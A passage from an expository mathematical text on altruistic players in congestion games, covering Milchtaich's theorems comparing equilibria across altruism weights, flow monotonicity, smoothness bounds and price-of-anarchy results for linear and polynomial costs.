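If the selfish game has a potential P, the game at weight α has the potential (1 − α)P + αC. Let x be a profile that minimises this function over all profiles, and let y be one that minimises the potential at a higher weight β, where β is at most 1. Then

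(1 − α)P(x) + αC(x) ≤ (1 − α)P(y) + αC(y),
(1 − β)P(y) + βC(y) ≤ (1 − β)P(x) + βC(x).

Multiply the first line by 1 − β and the second by 1 − α, then add them. The terms in P cancel, leaving

(β − α)C(y) ≤ (β − α)C(x),

so the total cost at y is no higher than at x. It is strictly lower if y is the only minimiser at weight β and x is a different profile. Milchtaich proves this for any function C, and α may be negative.

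We can also see this by drawing, for each profile, a straight line from its value of P at α = 0 to its value of C at α = 1. The minimisers at weight α are the profiles whose lines are lowest there. If another line becomes the lowest as α rises, it has crossed the previous lowest line from above, so it ends at a lower C.

The ten drivers from the earlier example, who choose between a road with cost t and a road with cost 10.5, move through six such lines:

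| Weight α | Drivers on the first road | P | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.056 | 10 | 55 | 100 |
| 0.056 to 0.188 | 9 | 55.5 | 91.5 |
| 0.188 to 0.357 | 8 | 57 | 85 |
| 0.357 to 0.583 | 7 | 59.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.583 to 0.9 | 6 | 63 | 78 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 5 | 67.5 | 77.5 |

Where two ranges meet, both numbers of drivers are equilibria. At α = 0.9, for instance, the total cost may be 78 or 77.5.

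In this game every equilibrium is a global minimiser of the potential, so the table covers all of them. But as we saw, that isn't true in general, and the theorem doesn't apply to equilibria that aren't global minimisers.

### A worse equilibrium that only altruists have

Milchtaich gives an example in which this gap makes the outcome worse. Two players share four resources, and each chooses either resource 1 alone or any two of resources 2, 3 and 4. With t users, the cost per user is t + 9 on resource 1, t + 2.5 on resource 2, and 2t + 1 on each of resources 3 and 4.

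The total cost is lowest when one player takes resources 2 and 3 and the other takes 2 and 4. Each then has a cost of 4.5 + 3 = 7.5, for a total of 15. This assignment is an equilibrium at every weight from 0 to 1.

Now suppose that Ann uses resource 1, at a cost of 10, and Bob uses resources 3 and 4, at a cost of 6. The total is 16. Ann's best alternative is to take resource 2 and one of Bob's resources. Her cost would fall by 1.5, to 8.5, and Bob's would rise by 2, to 8. She therefore stays if 2α is at least 1.5. Bob has no reason to move at any weight from 0 to 1.

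Below α = 0.75, every equilibrium is optimal. At α = 0.75 and above, there is also a second kind of equilibrium, with a total cost of 16. From there, a selfish Ann would move, and Bob would then switch from the resource they shared to resource 2, bringing both their costs to 7.5. An altruistic Ann stays where she is because her move would at first raise Bob's cost, so Bob never makes the switch that would help them both.

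This doesn't contradict the theorem. P is 14 at the optimum and 16 at the other equilibrium, so the optimum minimises the potential at every weight. But once the weight reaches 0.75, Ann can no longer lower the potential by moving alone.

### Moving players one at a time

To close the gap, we need a condition guaranteeing that whenever a profile doesn't minimise the potential, some player can lower it by changing her strategy. Milchtaich's condition depends only on which strategies players may choose, not on the costs. A congestion game has the *flow monotonicity property* if, for any two profiles y and x with different loads, some player can change her strategy in y so that the new load on every resource lies between its loads in y and x.

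Repeating such moves leads from y to the loads of x, and the load on each resource only rises or only falls along the way. A player who moves more than once never rejoins a resource she has left or leaves one she has joined. We can therefore move each player directly from her first strategy to her last, and each load will still change in only one direction.

Suppose that y is a selfish equilibrium and the players move in this way. Consider a player who moves after some of the others:

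- On each resource she joins, the load has not fallen since the start, so she pays at least as much as if she had moved first.
- On each resource she leaves, the load has not risen since the start, so she saves at most what she would have saved by moving first.

No player would have lowered her cost by moving first, because y is an equilibrium. Moving later is no better, so no player's cost falls when she moves. The potential changes by the sum of the movers' cost changes, so it is at least as high at x as at y. Since x could be any profile, y minimises the potential.

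The same argument works at weight α. As we saw earlier, the game then has the same equilibria as a congestion game in which each cost c(t) is replaced by (1 − α)c(t) + αMC(t), where MC is the marginal social cost. This replacement doesn't change the players' possible strategies, so the property still holds. The proof requires only that the replacement costs never fall as the load rises, which is true if marginal social cost never falls and α is between 0 and 1.

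This gives Milchtaich's theorem for atomic games. If a congestion game has the flow monotonicity property and marginal social costs never fall with load, then every equilibrium at a weight β between 0 and 1 has a total cost no higher than that of any equilibrium at a lower non-negative weight. At weight 1 every equilibrium is optimal. With linear costs at + b, the replacement cost is (1 + α)at + b − αa, which doesn't fall with load for any α ≥ −1, so the comparison also covers negative weights (spite) down to −1.

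The game with totals of 15 and 16 has linear costs but lacks the property. The loads on the four resources are 0, 2, 1 and 1 at the optimum, and 1, 0, 1 and 1 at the other equilibrium. The property would require the loads on resources 3 and 4 to stay at 1, but any move by one player changes at least one of them.

The condition on marginal social cost matters too. Suppose six drivers choose between two identical roads. Each driver's cost is 0 if she is alone on her road, 8 if the road has two or three drivers, and 10 if it has more. Selfish drivers always split three and three, and the total of 48 is optimal. But when α is at least 0.25, a split of five and one is also an equilibrium, with a total of 50. A driver who left the crowded road would save 2 but add 8 to the lone driver's cost. Two parallel roads have the flow monotonicity property, but here the marginal social cost falls from 16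 for the second driver on a road to 8 for the third.

### Which road networks have the property?

The property is easy to check when each player picks one resource from the same list. If the loads differ between two profiles, some resource is busier in the first than in the second and another is less busy, and a single player can move from one to the other. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) shows that all pure equilibria in these games have the same potential, and that an algorithm can find one in time proportional to the number of players times the number of resources. Chen and colleagues found that, with linear costs, the worst-case bound rises with the weight for congestion games in general but falls for these games.

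On larger networks where all drivers travel from the same origin to the same destination, the property holds for any number of drivers if the network is *extension-parallel*. A single road is extension-parallel, and we can build larger extension-parallel networks by placing two side by side or by adding a single road at the beginning or end of one. Every route in an extension-parallel network includes at least one road that no other route uses.

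Milchtaich credits Fotakis with proving earlier, in 2010, that every selfish equilibrium on these networks minimises the potential. *Sampling from the Gibbs Distribution in Congestion Games* (2021) gives a more geometric explanation. It proves that the potential, as a function of the number of players on each route, is M-convex, which is a discrete version of convexity. An M-convex function is at its global minimum if moving one unit from one coordinate to another can't lower it. A single driver who changes route makes exactly this kind of move.

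Players also reach equilibrium quickly on these networks. Fotakis showed that if selfish players switch to best responses one at a time, they reach equilibrium in at most as many steps as there are players, and *Discrete Convex Analysis* (2022) attributes this speed to the same kind of convexity. Altruists rank their routes as selfish players would under the replacement costs, so they are equally quick if marginal social costs never fall. In that case, by a result of Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky, they need not even revise their choices. If drivers of weight 1 enter an extension-parallel network one by one, and each takes the route that adds least to the total cost so far, they reach the optimum.

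The property also holds on the Wheatstone network, which is not extension-parallel. It has one route through a junction u, another through a junction v, and a one-way road from u to v. Braess's paradox occurs on this network, where opening the connecting road can slow down all selfish drivers. Every driver reaches the destination by either the last road from u or the last road from v, so the loads on those two roads add up to the number of drivers. If one load stays between its old and new values, so does the other. We can therefore ignore the last road from v, and without it the network is extension-parallel.

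The property fails when the connecting road is open in both directions. Suppose every road has cost t, and one driver crosses from u to v while the other crosses from v to u. Each uses three roads alone, so the total cost is 6. If neither crossed, the total would be 4. But if only one of them stops crossing, she shares the last road with the other driver. Her cost stays at 3, and the other driver's rises from 3 to 4. Neither driver gains by changing route alone at any weight from 0 to 1.

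Networks with the property keep it when we join them end to end, since each part can be treated separately, but not always when we place them side by side. This matters for *series-parallel* networks, which we can build from single roads by joining smaller networks in either way, without restriction. In an unpublished 2008 report, Singh concluded that every equilibrium at weight 1 is optimal on any series-parallel network with non-negative costs and marginal social costs that never fall.

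Milchtaich refutes this with the earlier example of two drivers, a halfway point and a direct road, which has equilibria with total costs of 8 and 7 at every weight from 0 to 1. The network is series-parallel because the two legs, each with a choice of two roads, are joined end to end, and the direct road runs alongside them.

Without the direct road, the network would have the flow monotonicity property, and the equilibrium with a total of 8 would be optimal. With the road, the drivers can't get from a total of 8 to 7 through permissible single moves, because the load on each of the two t² roads would have to stay at 1 throughout, and the first move changes one of these loads. Milchtaich proves that a network has the property even after we add a direct road from origin to destination if and only if the network is extension-parallel.

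### Divisible traffic and negligible drivers

When traffic is divisible, convexity can replace the flow monotonicity property. If the potential is convex, every equilibrium is a global minimiser, so the comparison theorem applies to all equilibria whatever the shape of the network.

When companies split their traffic between roads with linear costs, every equilibrium at a higher weight is at least as good as every equilibrium at a lower one. This holds for all weights α from −1 to 1, even if the companies have different sizes, origins and destinations, so their total cost in equilibrium never rises with α. Milchtaich also shows that the range from −1 to 1 divides into finitely many intervals, and that the total cost is either constant or strictly falling in each.

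In Milchtaich's example, three companies each send one unit of traffic and can divide it between a short route of three roads and a long route of four. The short routes have no roads in common. Each long route has one road to itself, with cost t + 2, and shares its other three roads with the short routes of the other companies. All the other roads have cost t. When all the traffic takes the short routes, the total cost is 9, which is the optimum.

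At that point, the short route has a cost of 3 per unit and the long one has a cost of 5, but a selfish company still sends some traffic on the long route because each unit it moves off the short route also lowers the cost of its remaining traffic there. Its marginal cost is therefore 6 on the short route and 5 on the long one. But traffic on the long route delays the other companies on three roads, which adds 3α to the company's marginal perceived cost on that route. The company keeps all its traffic on the short route if 5 + 3α is at least 6, that is, if α is at least 1/3.

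At lower weights, down to −1, each company sends a share (1 − 3α)/(10 − 4α) of its traffic by the long route, and the total cost is

C = 169·((1 − α)/(10 − 4α))² + 8.

| Weight α | Share on the long route | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.286 | 11.45 |
| −0.5 | 0.208 | 10.64 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 9.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.043 | 9.28 |
| 1/3 and above | 0 | 9 |

The total cost falls strictly up to α = 1/3 and is constant from there to α = 1.

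When each driver is negligible, costs need not be linear. If costs and marginal social costs are strictly increasing on every road, the equilibrium loads uniquely minimise the potential at each weight from 0 to 1, so raising the weight strictly lowers the total cost whenever it changes the loads. If a continuum of drivers of total size 2 replaces the two drivers on the network with the halfway point, the bad equilibrium disappears, and the total cost falls from 4.88 at α = 0 to 4.72 at α = 1.

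When the potential isn't convex, an equilibrium at a higher weight can still be worse than one at a lower weight. For the two farmers with a shared well, the equal equilibrium at α = 1 has a total cost of 1.545, higher than the 1.5 of an unequal one at α = 0.8.

### Games without a potential

Splittable games with nonlinear costs generally have no potential, but the condition that guaranteed a single equilibrium earlier also gives the comparison. Suppose that the stacked marginal costs F are monotone and C is convex. Let x be an equilibrium at weight α and y an equilibrium at a higher weight β, with both weights between 0 and 1. The first-order conditions are

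((1 − α)F(x) + α∇C(x))·(y − x) ≥ 0,
((1 − β)F(y) + β∇C(y))·(x − y) ≥ 0.

Again we multiply the first by 1 − β and the second by 1 − α, then add. The terms in F combine into −(1 − α)(1 − β)(F(x) − F(y))·(x − y), which is never positive because F is monotone. The remaining terms must therefore add up to at least zero:

α(1 − β)∇C(x)·(y − x) + β(1 − α)∇C(y)·(x − y) ≥ 0.

Because C is convex, ∇C(x)·(y − x) is at most C(y) − C(x), and ∇C(y)·(x − y) is at most C(x) − C(y). Substituting these bounds gives (β − α)(C(x) − C(y)) ≥ 0, so the total cost at y is no higher than at x. The argument covers splittable games with linear, quadratic or cubic costs, for any number of companies.

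Milchtaich's most general theorem uses a global version of static stability and requires neither convexity nor continuous strategies. A profile y is *globally weakly stable* if players who move from it one by one to any other profile x never gain on average, and *globally stable* if they always lose on average.

A globally weakly stable profile is always an equilibrium, because x may differ from y in only one player's strategy, and the average is then that player's cost change. The converse is false. In the left-right game, it is an equilibrium for two selfish players to both go right. If they switch to left one after the other, the first raises her cost by 1 and the second lowers hers by 2. These changes sum to -1, so the equilibrium is not globally weakly stable. In a game with a potential, the globally weakly stable profiles are exactly the global minimisers of the potential.

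The theorem states that if x is globally weakly stable at weight α, and y is globally weakly stable at weight β, where α < β ≤ 1, then the total cost at y is no higher than at x. If y is globally stable and differs from x, the total cost is strictly lower at y. A profile that is globally weakly stable at weight 1 is a social optimum. The proof is similar to the one for static stability in the last section, but simpler because both inequalities hold for any pair of profiles, not only for profiles close enough together.

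The theorem can apply even when altruism leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. Suppose two players each choose a safe or a risky action. The safe action always costs 1. The risky one costs nothing if both players choose it, and 4 if only one does. Both playing safe and both taking the risk are equilibria at every weight from 0 to 1. When two players switch from safe to risky, the first adds 3 to her own cost and the second saves 1, while the total cost falls by 2. Their perceived costs therefore change by

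2(1 − α) − 2α = 2 − 4α

in all. Playing safe is globally stable below α = 1/2, and taking the risk is globally stable above it. In games like this one, with two players, two actions and two symmetric equilibria, Milchtaich notes that global stability is the same as risk dominance. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action prefers the risk-dominant one. So a higher weight doesn't remove the worse equilibrium here, but it changes which of the two a player would choose under that uncertainty.

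In some games every equilibrium is globally stable. For symmetric two-player games, Milchtaich gives a sufficient condition called *symmetric substitutability*, which says that a player gains less by switching from y to x if the other player uses x than if she uses y. If y is an equilibrium strategy, the first player to switch doesn't gain, so the second loses by switching. At weight α, the difference between the two players' gains from switching is 1 + α times what it is for selfish players. So if the condition holds for selfish players, it also holds at every weight above −1.

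Two identical firms that compete in output satisfy this condition if their total revenue is a strictly concave function of their total output. Suppose production is free and the price is 1 − Q, where Q is the firms' combined output. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm produces 1/(3 + α) and earns (1 + α)/(3 + α)². This profit rises from 0.08 at α = −0.5 to 0.111 at α = 0 and 0.125 at α = 1. At α = 1, the firms together earn as much as a monopoly would.

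## How does the worst equilibrium compare with the optimum as the weight rises?

A road authority that sets tolls before it knows how traffic will develop may want a guarantee that holds for every network of a certain kind. The price of anarchy over a family of games provides one, because at each weight α it is determined by the worst equilibrium in the worst game of the family. The theorems of the last section compare equilibria within one game, so they don't bound how bad an equilibrium can be across many games.

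As α rises from 0 to 1, this ratio falls in some families and rises in others. In the table, all players have the same weight, and linear costs have the form at + b, with a and b non-negative.

| Family of games | Largest ratio | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic, linear costs | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Atomic, linear costs, one resource each from a common list (pure equilibria) | 4/(3 + α) | 1.333 | 1.143 | 1 |
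| Nonatomic, linear costs | 4/((1 + α)(3 − α)) | 1.333 | 1.067 | 1 |
| Splittable, linear costs | at most 1/(1 + α) + 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.167 | 1 |
| n players who split fixed costs equally | n/(1 − α) | n | 2n | unbounded |
| Valid utility games (defined below) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

### The smoothness method

Many of these bounds come from one kind of proof, which the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden generalized in 2009 and called smoothness. Chen and colleagues adapted it to altruists.

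Let s be an equilibrium at weight α and s* an optimum. Write C_−i for the total cost to everyone except player i, and (s*_i, s_−i) for the profile in which player i alone has switched from s to her part of the optimum. She does not gain by switching, so

C_i(s) + αC_−i(s) ≤ C_i(s*_i, s_−i) + αC_−i(s*_i, s_−i).

Moving αC_−i(s) to the right and adding over all players gives

C(s) ≤ the sum over players of [C_i(s*_i, s_−i) + α(C_−i(s*_i, s_−i) − C_−i(s))].

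The game is smooth at weight α, with constants λ and μ, if the right side is at most λC(s*) + μC(s) for every two profiles s and s*. If μ is below 1, it follows that C(s) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s), and therefore

C(s) ≤ (λ/(1 − μ))·C(s*).

All the work in a particular family lies in finding good values of λ and μ.

The proof uses the equilibrium condition only once per player, for the switch to s*_i, a strategy that does not depend on what the others do. The same inequalities therefore hold on average when players randomise, so the bound extends to every coarse correlated equilibrium. Such an equilibrium is a probability distribution over profiles in which no player would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. Special cases include mixed equilibria, in which the players randomise independently, and correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a profile and tells each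 player only her own part, which she has no reason to disobey.

The bound also applies to players who are still learning. Suppose they repeat the game many times, and in the long run no player's average perceived cost is noticeably higher than if that player had used the best single strategy throughout. Chen and colleagues show that the average total cost then stays within the same bound, even if play never converges.

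Because the smoothness inequality is linear in α, a weighted average of an inequality that holds at weight 0 and one that holds at weight 1 gives an inequality for any weight in between. The resulting ratio λ/(1 − μ) lies between the two original ratios, so the method's best bound at an intermediate weight is at least as good as the weaker of the bounds at weights 0 and 1.

### Atomic games with linear costs

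Caragiannis and colleagues found the ratio (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) for pure equilibria. Chen and colleagues noticed that the proof was a smoothness argument, so the ratio also holds for coarse correlated equilibria.

We only need to consider resources with cost *t*, because after scaling *a* and *b* to whole numbers, we can replace a resource with cost *at* + *b* by *a* copies that all its users share and *b* private copies for each player.

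Suppose x players use a resource at s and y players use it at s*. A player who joins it pays x + 1 and adds 1 to the cost of each of the x players already there, which she counts as αx. A player who leaves saves 1 for each of the other x − 1 users. In the sum above, y players join and x players leave, each on her own, so the resource contributes at most

y((1 + α)x + 1) − αx(x − 1).

(A player who uses the resource in both profiles neither joins nor leaves. Counting her as if she did both only raises the sum.) The resource's total cost is x² at s and y² at s*, and for all non-negative whole numbers x and y

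y((1 + α)x + 1) − αx(x − 1) ≤ ((5 + 4α)/3)·y² + ((1 − α)/3)·x².

So λ = (5 + 4α)/3 and μ = (1 − α)/3, which gives the ratio (5 + 4α)/(2 + α).

The proof depends on players being indivisible, since the inequality fails for some fractional values, such as x = 1.5 and y = 1. The two sides of the inequality are equal when y = 1 and x is either 1 or 2, so in a worst case each resource has one player at the optimum and one or two at the equilibrium.

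Chen and colleagues give such a game with three players arranged in a circle. Each player owns a large resource with cost (1 + α)t and a small one with cost t. A player can use either her own two resources or the other two players' large resources and the next player's small one.

If all players use their own resources, each has a cost of 2 + α, and this outcome is the optimum. If they all use the others' resources, each large resource has two users and each small one has one, so each player has a cost of 2·2(1 + α) + 1 = 5 + 4α.

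Suppose one player goes back to her own resources. Her large resource then has three users and her small one has two, so her own cost is 3(1 + α) + 2 = 5 + 3α, which is α less than before. The other players' costs rise by a total of 2(1 + α) + 1 on her resources and fall by 2(1 + α) on the large resources she left. Their total cost therefore rises by 1, which she counts as α, exactly offsetting her saving. She gains nothing by going back alone, although all three would gain by going back together.

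### A different worst game at each weight

In this example the cost of the large resources depends on α, so each weight gives a different game. Fixing that cost at kt, with k between 1 and 2, keeps the game the same at every weight. A player who goes back alone then lowers their own cost by k − 1 and still raises the others' total cost by 1, so the bad profile is an equilibrium only if α is at least k − 1. The only other equilibrium at any weight from 0 to 1 is the optimum.

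| k | Total cost of the bad profile divided by the optimum | Weights at which it is an equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 1.25 | 2.667 | 0.25 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 3 | only 1 |

The formula (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) gives the ratio for the worst of these games at each weight, the one with k = 1 + α. No single finite game could produce this curve. As Milchtaich notes, a finite game has only finitely many possible total costs, so its ratio can jump but cannot rise gradually.

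Milchtaich therefore distinguishes the worst case over a family of games from the effect of altruism in one game. A rising worst case does not mean that more altruistic drivers would make a particular town's traffic worse. In many games with linear costs, including all those with the flow monotonicity property, the ratio never rises with the weight.

The worst equilibrium can also get worse within a single game as the weight rises. When k = 2, every equilibrium is optimal at any weight from 0 up to but not including 1, but at full altruism the players can get stuck at three times the optimum. Chen and colleagues explain this by the number of people whom one move affects. An altruist considers the harm to all of them, so she refuses some moves that a selfish player would make, and more profiles become equilibria.

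A computer searching for the traffic plan with the lowest total cost by rerouting one driver at a time could, like fully altruistic drivers, stop at a plan whose total cost is three times the optimum.

The best equilibrium may improve if altruism makes more profiles into equilibria. The *price of stability* is the total cost of the best equilibrium divided by the optimal total cost, at its largest over a family of games. For atomic games with linear costs, Chen and colleagues show that it is at most 2/(1 + α). When every resource has cost t, the potential at weight α is at least (1 + α)/2 times the total cost and at most the total cost. The equilibrium that minimises the potential therefore has a total cost of at most 2/(1 + α) times the optimum.

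Bilò (2013), in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, found the exact value by combining this argument with the equilibrium conditions. On the scale of α it is

(1 + √3)/(α + √3),

which falls from 1.577 for selfish players to 1 for full altruists. The ratio for the worst equilibrium rises by 0.5 over the same range, and the ratio for the best one falls by slightly more.

### Sharing a fixed cost

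The worst case deteriorates much faster in fair cost-sharing games, where the users of each resource split its fixed cost equally. Each extra user therefore lowers everyone else's share.

Suppose ten people can use either of two facilities, which cost 1 and 20. If all ten use the expensive one, each pays 2. If one person moves to the cheap one, she pays 1 instead of 2, but the other nine together pay 20 instead of 18. At α = 0.5 she counts their loss of 2 as 1, which cancels her saving, so she has no reason to move. This equilibrium costs 20 times the optimum, while an equilibrium among ten selfish players costs at most 10 times the optimum.

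With n players and an expensive facility that costs n/(1 − α), the same calculation gives a ratio of n/(1 − α). Chen and colleagues prove that no cost-sharing game has a higher ratio by showing that these games are smooth with λ = n and μ = α. The factor n appears because a player who switches to her part of the optimum may have to pay the full cost of resources that n players would share in the optimum. At α = 1, the players can be stuck at a facility of any price, because a single player who leaves adds the cost of the cheap facility to the total and saves the group nothing.

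The best equilibrium again improves as α rises. The price of stability is at most (1 − α)H_n + α, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For ten players, this bound falls from 2.93 at α = 0 to 1 at α = 1.

### When altruism makes no difference

In a valid utility game, players choose sets of resources, such as sites for shops, and try to maximise their payoffs. Group welfare depends only on which resources are in use. Using another resource never lowers welfare, but it adds less when more are already in use. Each player's payoff is at least the amount her choice adds to group welfare, and the payoffs sum to at most the group welfare. An altruist gives weight α to group welfare. The price of anarchy is the optimal welfare divided by the welfare at the worst equilibrium.

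Optimal welfare is twice the welfare of the worst equilibrium at every weight. An example from Chen and colleagues attains this ratio. In it, welfare is the number of sites in use by two firms. The first firm must choose site 1 or site 2 and earns 1 either way. The second can choose site 1 or stay out, and earns 1 only if it is at site 1 while the first is at site 2. Suppose the first firm is at site 1 and the second stays out. If either firm alone changes its choice, its payoff and the welfare stay the same, so neither has a reason to move at any weight. Welfare is 1, but it would be 2 if both moved.

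The proof for selfish players requires only that a player's payoff be at least what she adds to welfare. Mixing her payoff with welfare preserves this relation, so the same proof works for altruists. An earlier result had shown that the ratio in these games stays at 2 even when some additional players behave arbitrarily. Chen and colleagues contrast this with the finding that altruism does not improve the guarantee.

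### One resource each

Caragiannis and colleagues also show that the ratio for pure equilibria is 4/(3 + α) when every player picks one resource from the same list and costs are linear. These games have the flow monotonicity property, so the last section would lead us to expect the ratio to fall to 1, as it does at α = 1.

Two drivers are enough to reach this bound. Suppose one road has a cost of t per driver when t drivers use it, and the other has a constant cost of 2 + α per driver. If both drivers take the first road, each has a cost of 2 and the total is 4. A driver who switches raises her own cost by α and lowers the other driver's by 1. She gives that reduction a weight of α, so she gains nothing by switching. The optimum puts one driver on each road, for a total of 3 + α, so the ratio is 4/(3 + α).

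The common list matters because, if players can choose from different lists, some games in which each player picks a single resource come arbitrarily close to the full ratio of (5 + 4α)/(2 + α).

The improvement also depends on the players not randomising. Suppose m players each pick one of m identical resources at random, and a resource used by t players costs each of them t. A player then expects to share her resource with (m − 1)/m others, so the expected total cost is 2m − 1, while the optimum is m. Her choice of resource changes neither her own expected cost nor the others', so this is an equilibrium at every weight. The ratio is 2 − 1/m, which approaches 2 as m grows. A smoothness argument always covers mixed equilibria, so it cannot prove the bound of 4/(3 + α), and the proof has to use properties specific to pure equilibria.

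### Negligible drivers

For nonatomic games, Chen and colleagues show that the worst network always has the form of Pigou's two roads. Let y be the load on a road at an equilibrium of weight α, and x its load at the optimum. Drivers at the equilibrium use only routes with the lowest perceived cost, so the sum over roads of

(y − x)(c(y) + αy·c′(y))

is at most zero. Now suppose that some number σ satisfies

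x·c(x) + (y − x)(c(y) + αy·c′(y)) ≥ y·c(y)/σ

on every road. Adding up over the roads shows that the optimal total cost is at least 1/σ times the equilibrium total cost, so the price of anarchy is at most σ.

When x is less than y, the left side is the total cost on a pair of roads. Of y units of traffic, x stay on the original road and y − x take a road with the constant cost c(y) + αy·c′(y). That cost is just high enough that all y units would stay on the original road if the drivers were altruists of weight α. The smallest possible σ is therefore the ratio in the worst such pair, and no larger network can have a higher ratio.

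For linear costs, let the first road cost t when it carries t units of traffic, and let the second cost 1 + α. There is one unit of traffic in total. At equilibrium, everybody takes the first road, at a total cost of 1. At the optimum, (1 + α)/2 of the traffic takes the first road and the total cost is (1 + α)(3 − α)/4. The ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is therefore 4/((1 + α)(3 − α)), which is 1.067 at α = 0.5. On Pigou's original roads, where the second road costs 1 at every weight, the ratio at α = 0.5 was 1.037.

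For polynomial costs of degree at most k with non-negative coefficients, the worst pair has costs t^k and 1 + αk. Again all drivers take the first road, at a total cost of 1, while the optimum puts ((1 + αk)/(1 + k))^(1/k) of them there. The ratio is

1/[1 + αk − k·((1 + αk)/(1 + k))^(1 + 1/k)].

| Costs | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Degree 1 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
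| Degree 2 | 1.63 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Degree 4 | 2.15 | 1.71 | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Limit for high degrees | unbounded | 3.03 | 1.68 | 1.18 |
| 1/α | unbounded | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Even a small weight makes a large difference when costs rise steeply. If drivers are selfish, no single bound on the ratio of their total cost to the optimum holds for polynomials of every degree, but if they give the total a weight of only 0.1, their total cost is at most about three times the optimum.

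Chen and colleagues state that the ratio approaches 1/α as the degree grows. Milchtaich points out that this is a mistake and that the limit is

1/(α(1 − ln α)).

To check this, let r = (1 + αk)/(1 + k), which approaches α as k grows. The denominator of the formula is 1 + αk − k·r·r^(1/k). For large k, r^(1/k) is close to 1 + (ln α)/k, so the denominator is close to (1 + αk − kr) − r·ln α. The bracketed part equals r, so the denominator approaches α − α·ln α.

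The value 1/α is still an upper bound because, with non-negative costs, the potential at weight α lies between αC and C. If y minimises the potential and x is the optimum, then αC(y) is at most the potential at y, which is at most the potential at x, which is at most C(x), so C(y) is at most C(x)/α. Milchtaich uses the same argument for atomic games with the flow monotonicity property, provided that costs are non-negative and marginal social costs never fall.

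For convex costs in general, 1/α is the best possible bound. Take a road that is free up to a load of 0.99, after which its cost rises linearly to 1 at a load of 1. At α = 0.25, drivers perceive a cost of 1 + 0.25·100 = 26 when the road is full, so they will all stay on it if the alternative costs 26, and the total cost is 1. Sending 0.01 of the traffic to the other road would reduce the total to 0.26, so the ratio is 3.85, and a steeper rise brings it as close to 1/α = 4 as we like. Powers of t cannot reproduce this behaviour, because their cost falls too gradually when traffic leaves. At a load of 1 − 1/k, the cost t^k is still about 37 per cent of its value at full load when k is large.

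### Companies that split their traffic

Milchtaich shows that when companies can divide their traffic and costs are linear, the ratio is at most 1/(1 + α) + 1/2 for any weight −1 < α ≤ 1. As α rises from 0 to 1, this bound falls from 1.5 to 1, whereas the ratio in atomic games with the same costs rises from 2.5 to 3.

The proof extends a method that Cominetti and colleagues used for selfish companies in 2009, and for linear costs it is short. On a road with cost at, let company i send y_i at the equilibrium and x_i at the optimum, and let y and x be the total loads. The company's marginal perceived cost is a((1 + α)y + (1 − α)y_i). By the first-order condition, the equilibrium total cost is at most the sum over roads of

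a[(1 + α)xy − αy² + (1 − α)·(the sum over companies of y_i(x_i − y_i))].

Each y_i(x_i − y_i) is at most x_i²/4, so the sum over companies is at most x²/4. What remains to show is that

(1 + α)xy − αy² + (1 − α)x²/4 ≤ x² + ((1 − α)/(3 + α))·y².

This holds because the right side minus the left is ((3 + α)x − 2(1 + α)y)²/(4(3 + α)), which is never negative. So we can take λ = 1 and μ = (1 − α)/(3 + α), which gives the bound. A constant term b in the cost does not affect the argument.

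This proof needs to consider only small shifts towards the optimum because a company can move a little of its traffic at a time, whereas a player in an atomic game has to jump there in one step. For the same reason, a company cannot get stuck away from the optimum when it is fully altruistic.

With N companies, the bound improves slightly to 1/(1 + α + (1 − α)/N) + 1/2. For three selfish companies (α = 0), the bound is 1.25. In the earlier example of three companies with short and long routes, the selfish equilibrium had a total cost of 9.69 against an optimum of 9, a ratio of only 1.08.

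### Caring more about others than about oneself

Above α = 1, or ξ = 1/2 on the scale of Caragiannis and colleagues, players care more about each other person's cost than about their own. The ratio for atomic games with linear costs is then (2 − ξ)/(1 − ξ), which in terms of α is simply

2 + α.

It starts from 3 at α = 1 and grows without limit.

An example with two commuters shows how this happens. Each has a car park beside her own office, where parking costs t if t people use it. Suppose each parks at the other's office and walks back, at an extra cost of 1 + α. Each then has a total cost of 2 + α, although both would have a cost of only 1 if they parked at their own offices. If only one of them switches to her own office, she shares the car park with the other and her cost is 2. She saves α, but the other's cost rises by 1, which she counts as α. Neither commuter therefore gains by switching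 alone, so the arrangement is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium at weights below 1, but there the game with three players in a circle is slightly worse.

When all players pick one resource from a common list, the ratio for pure equilibria above α = 1 is (3 + α)/4, the inverse of the formula below 1. The earlier game with two drivers and roads that cost t and 2 + α is a worst case both below and above α = 1. Above 1, the total cost is lowest when both drivers share the first road, at 4, but one driver may stay on the second road to avoid raising the other's cost, which makes the total 3 + α. The ratio returns to the selfish value of 4/3 at α = 7/3, or ξ = 0.7. Up to that point, the guarantee for these games is better than with selfish players.

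Excessive altruism can also spoil the best equilibrium. If the second road costs slightly less than 2 + α, sharing the first road is no longer an equilibrium, because one of the drivers would insist on leaving. In every equilibrium the drivers then take different roads. Over all atomic games with linear costs, Bilò finds that the price of stability for α ≥ 1 is

(3 − √3 + (√3 − 1)α)/2,

which rises from 1 without limit.

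At ξ = 1, players care only about other players' costs. In the two-road game, at least one driver then takes the constant road in every equilibrium, however high its cost, so the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is unbounded even for the best equilibrium.

With two players, this extreme case coincides with an older idea, the *Berge equilibrium*, named after the mathematician Claude Berge. In a Berge equilibrium, if any one player keeps her strategy, the others cannot lower her cost by changing theirs. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, no player can lower her own cost by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs.

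Such mutual concern sometimes leads to the optimum. In the earlier game where two players are careful or careless, both being careless remained an equilibrium even at α = 1. But a player who cares only about the other is always careful, because this lowers the other's cost whatever the other does. The only Berge equilibrium is therefore the optimum, where both are careful.

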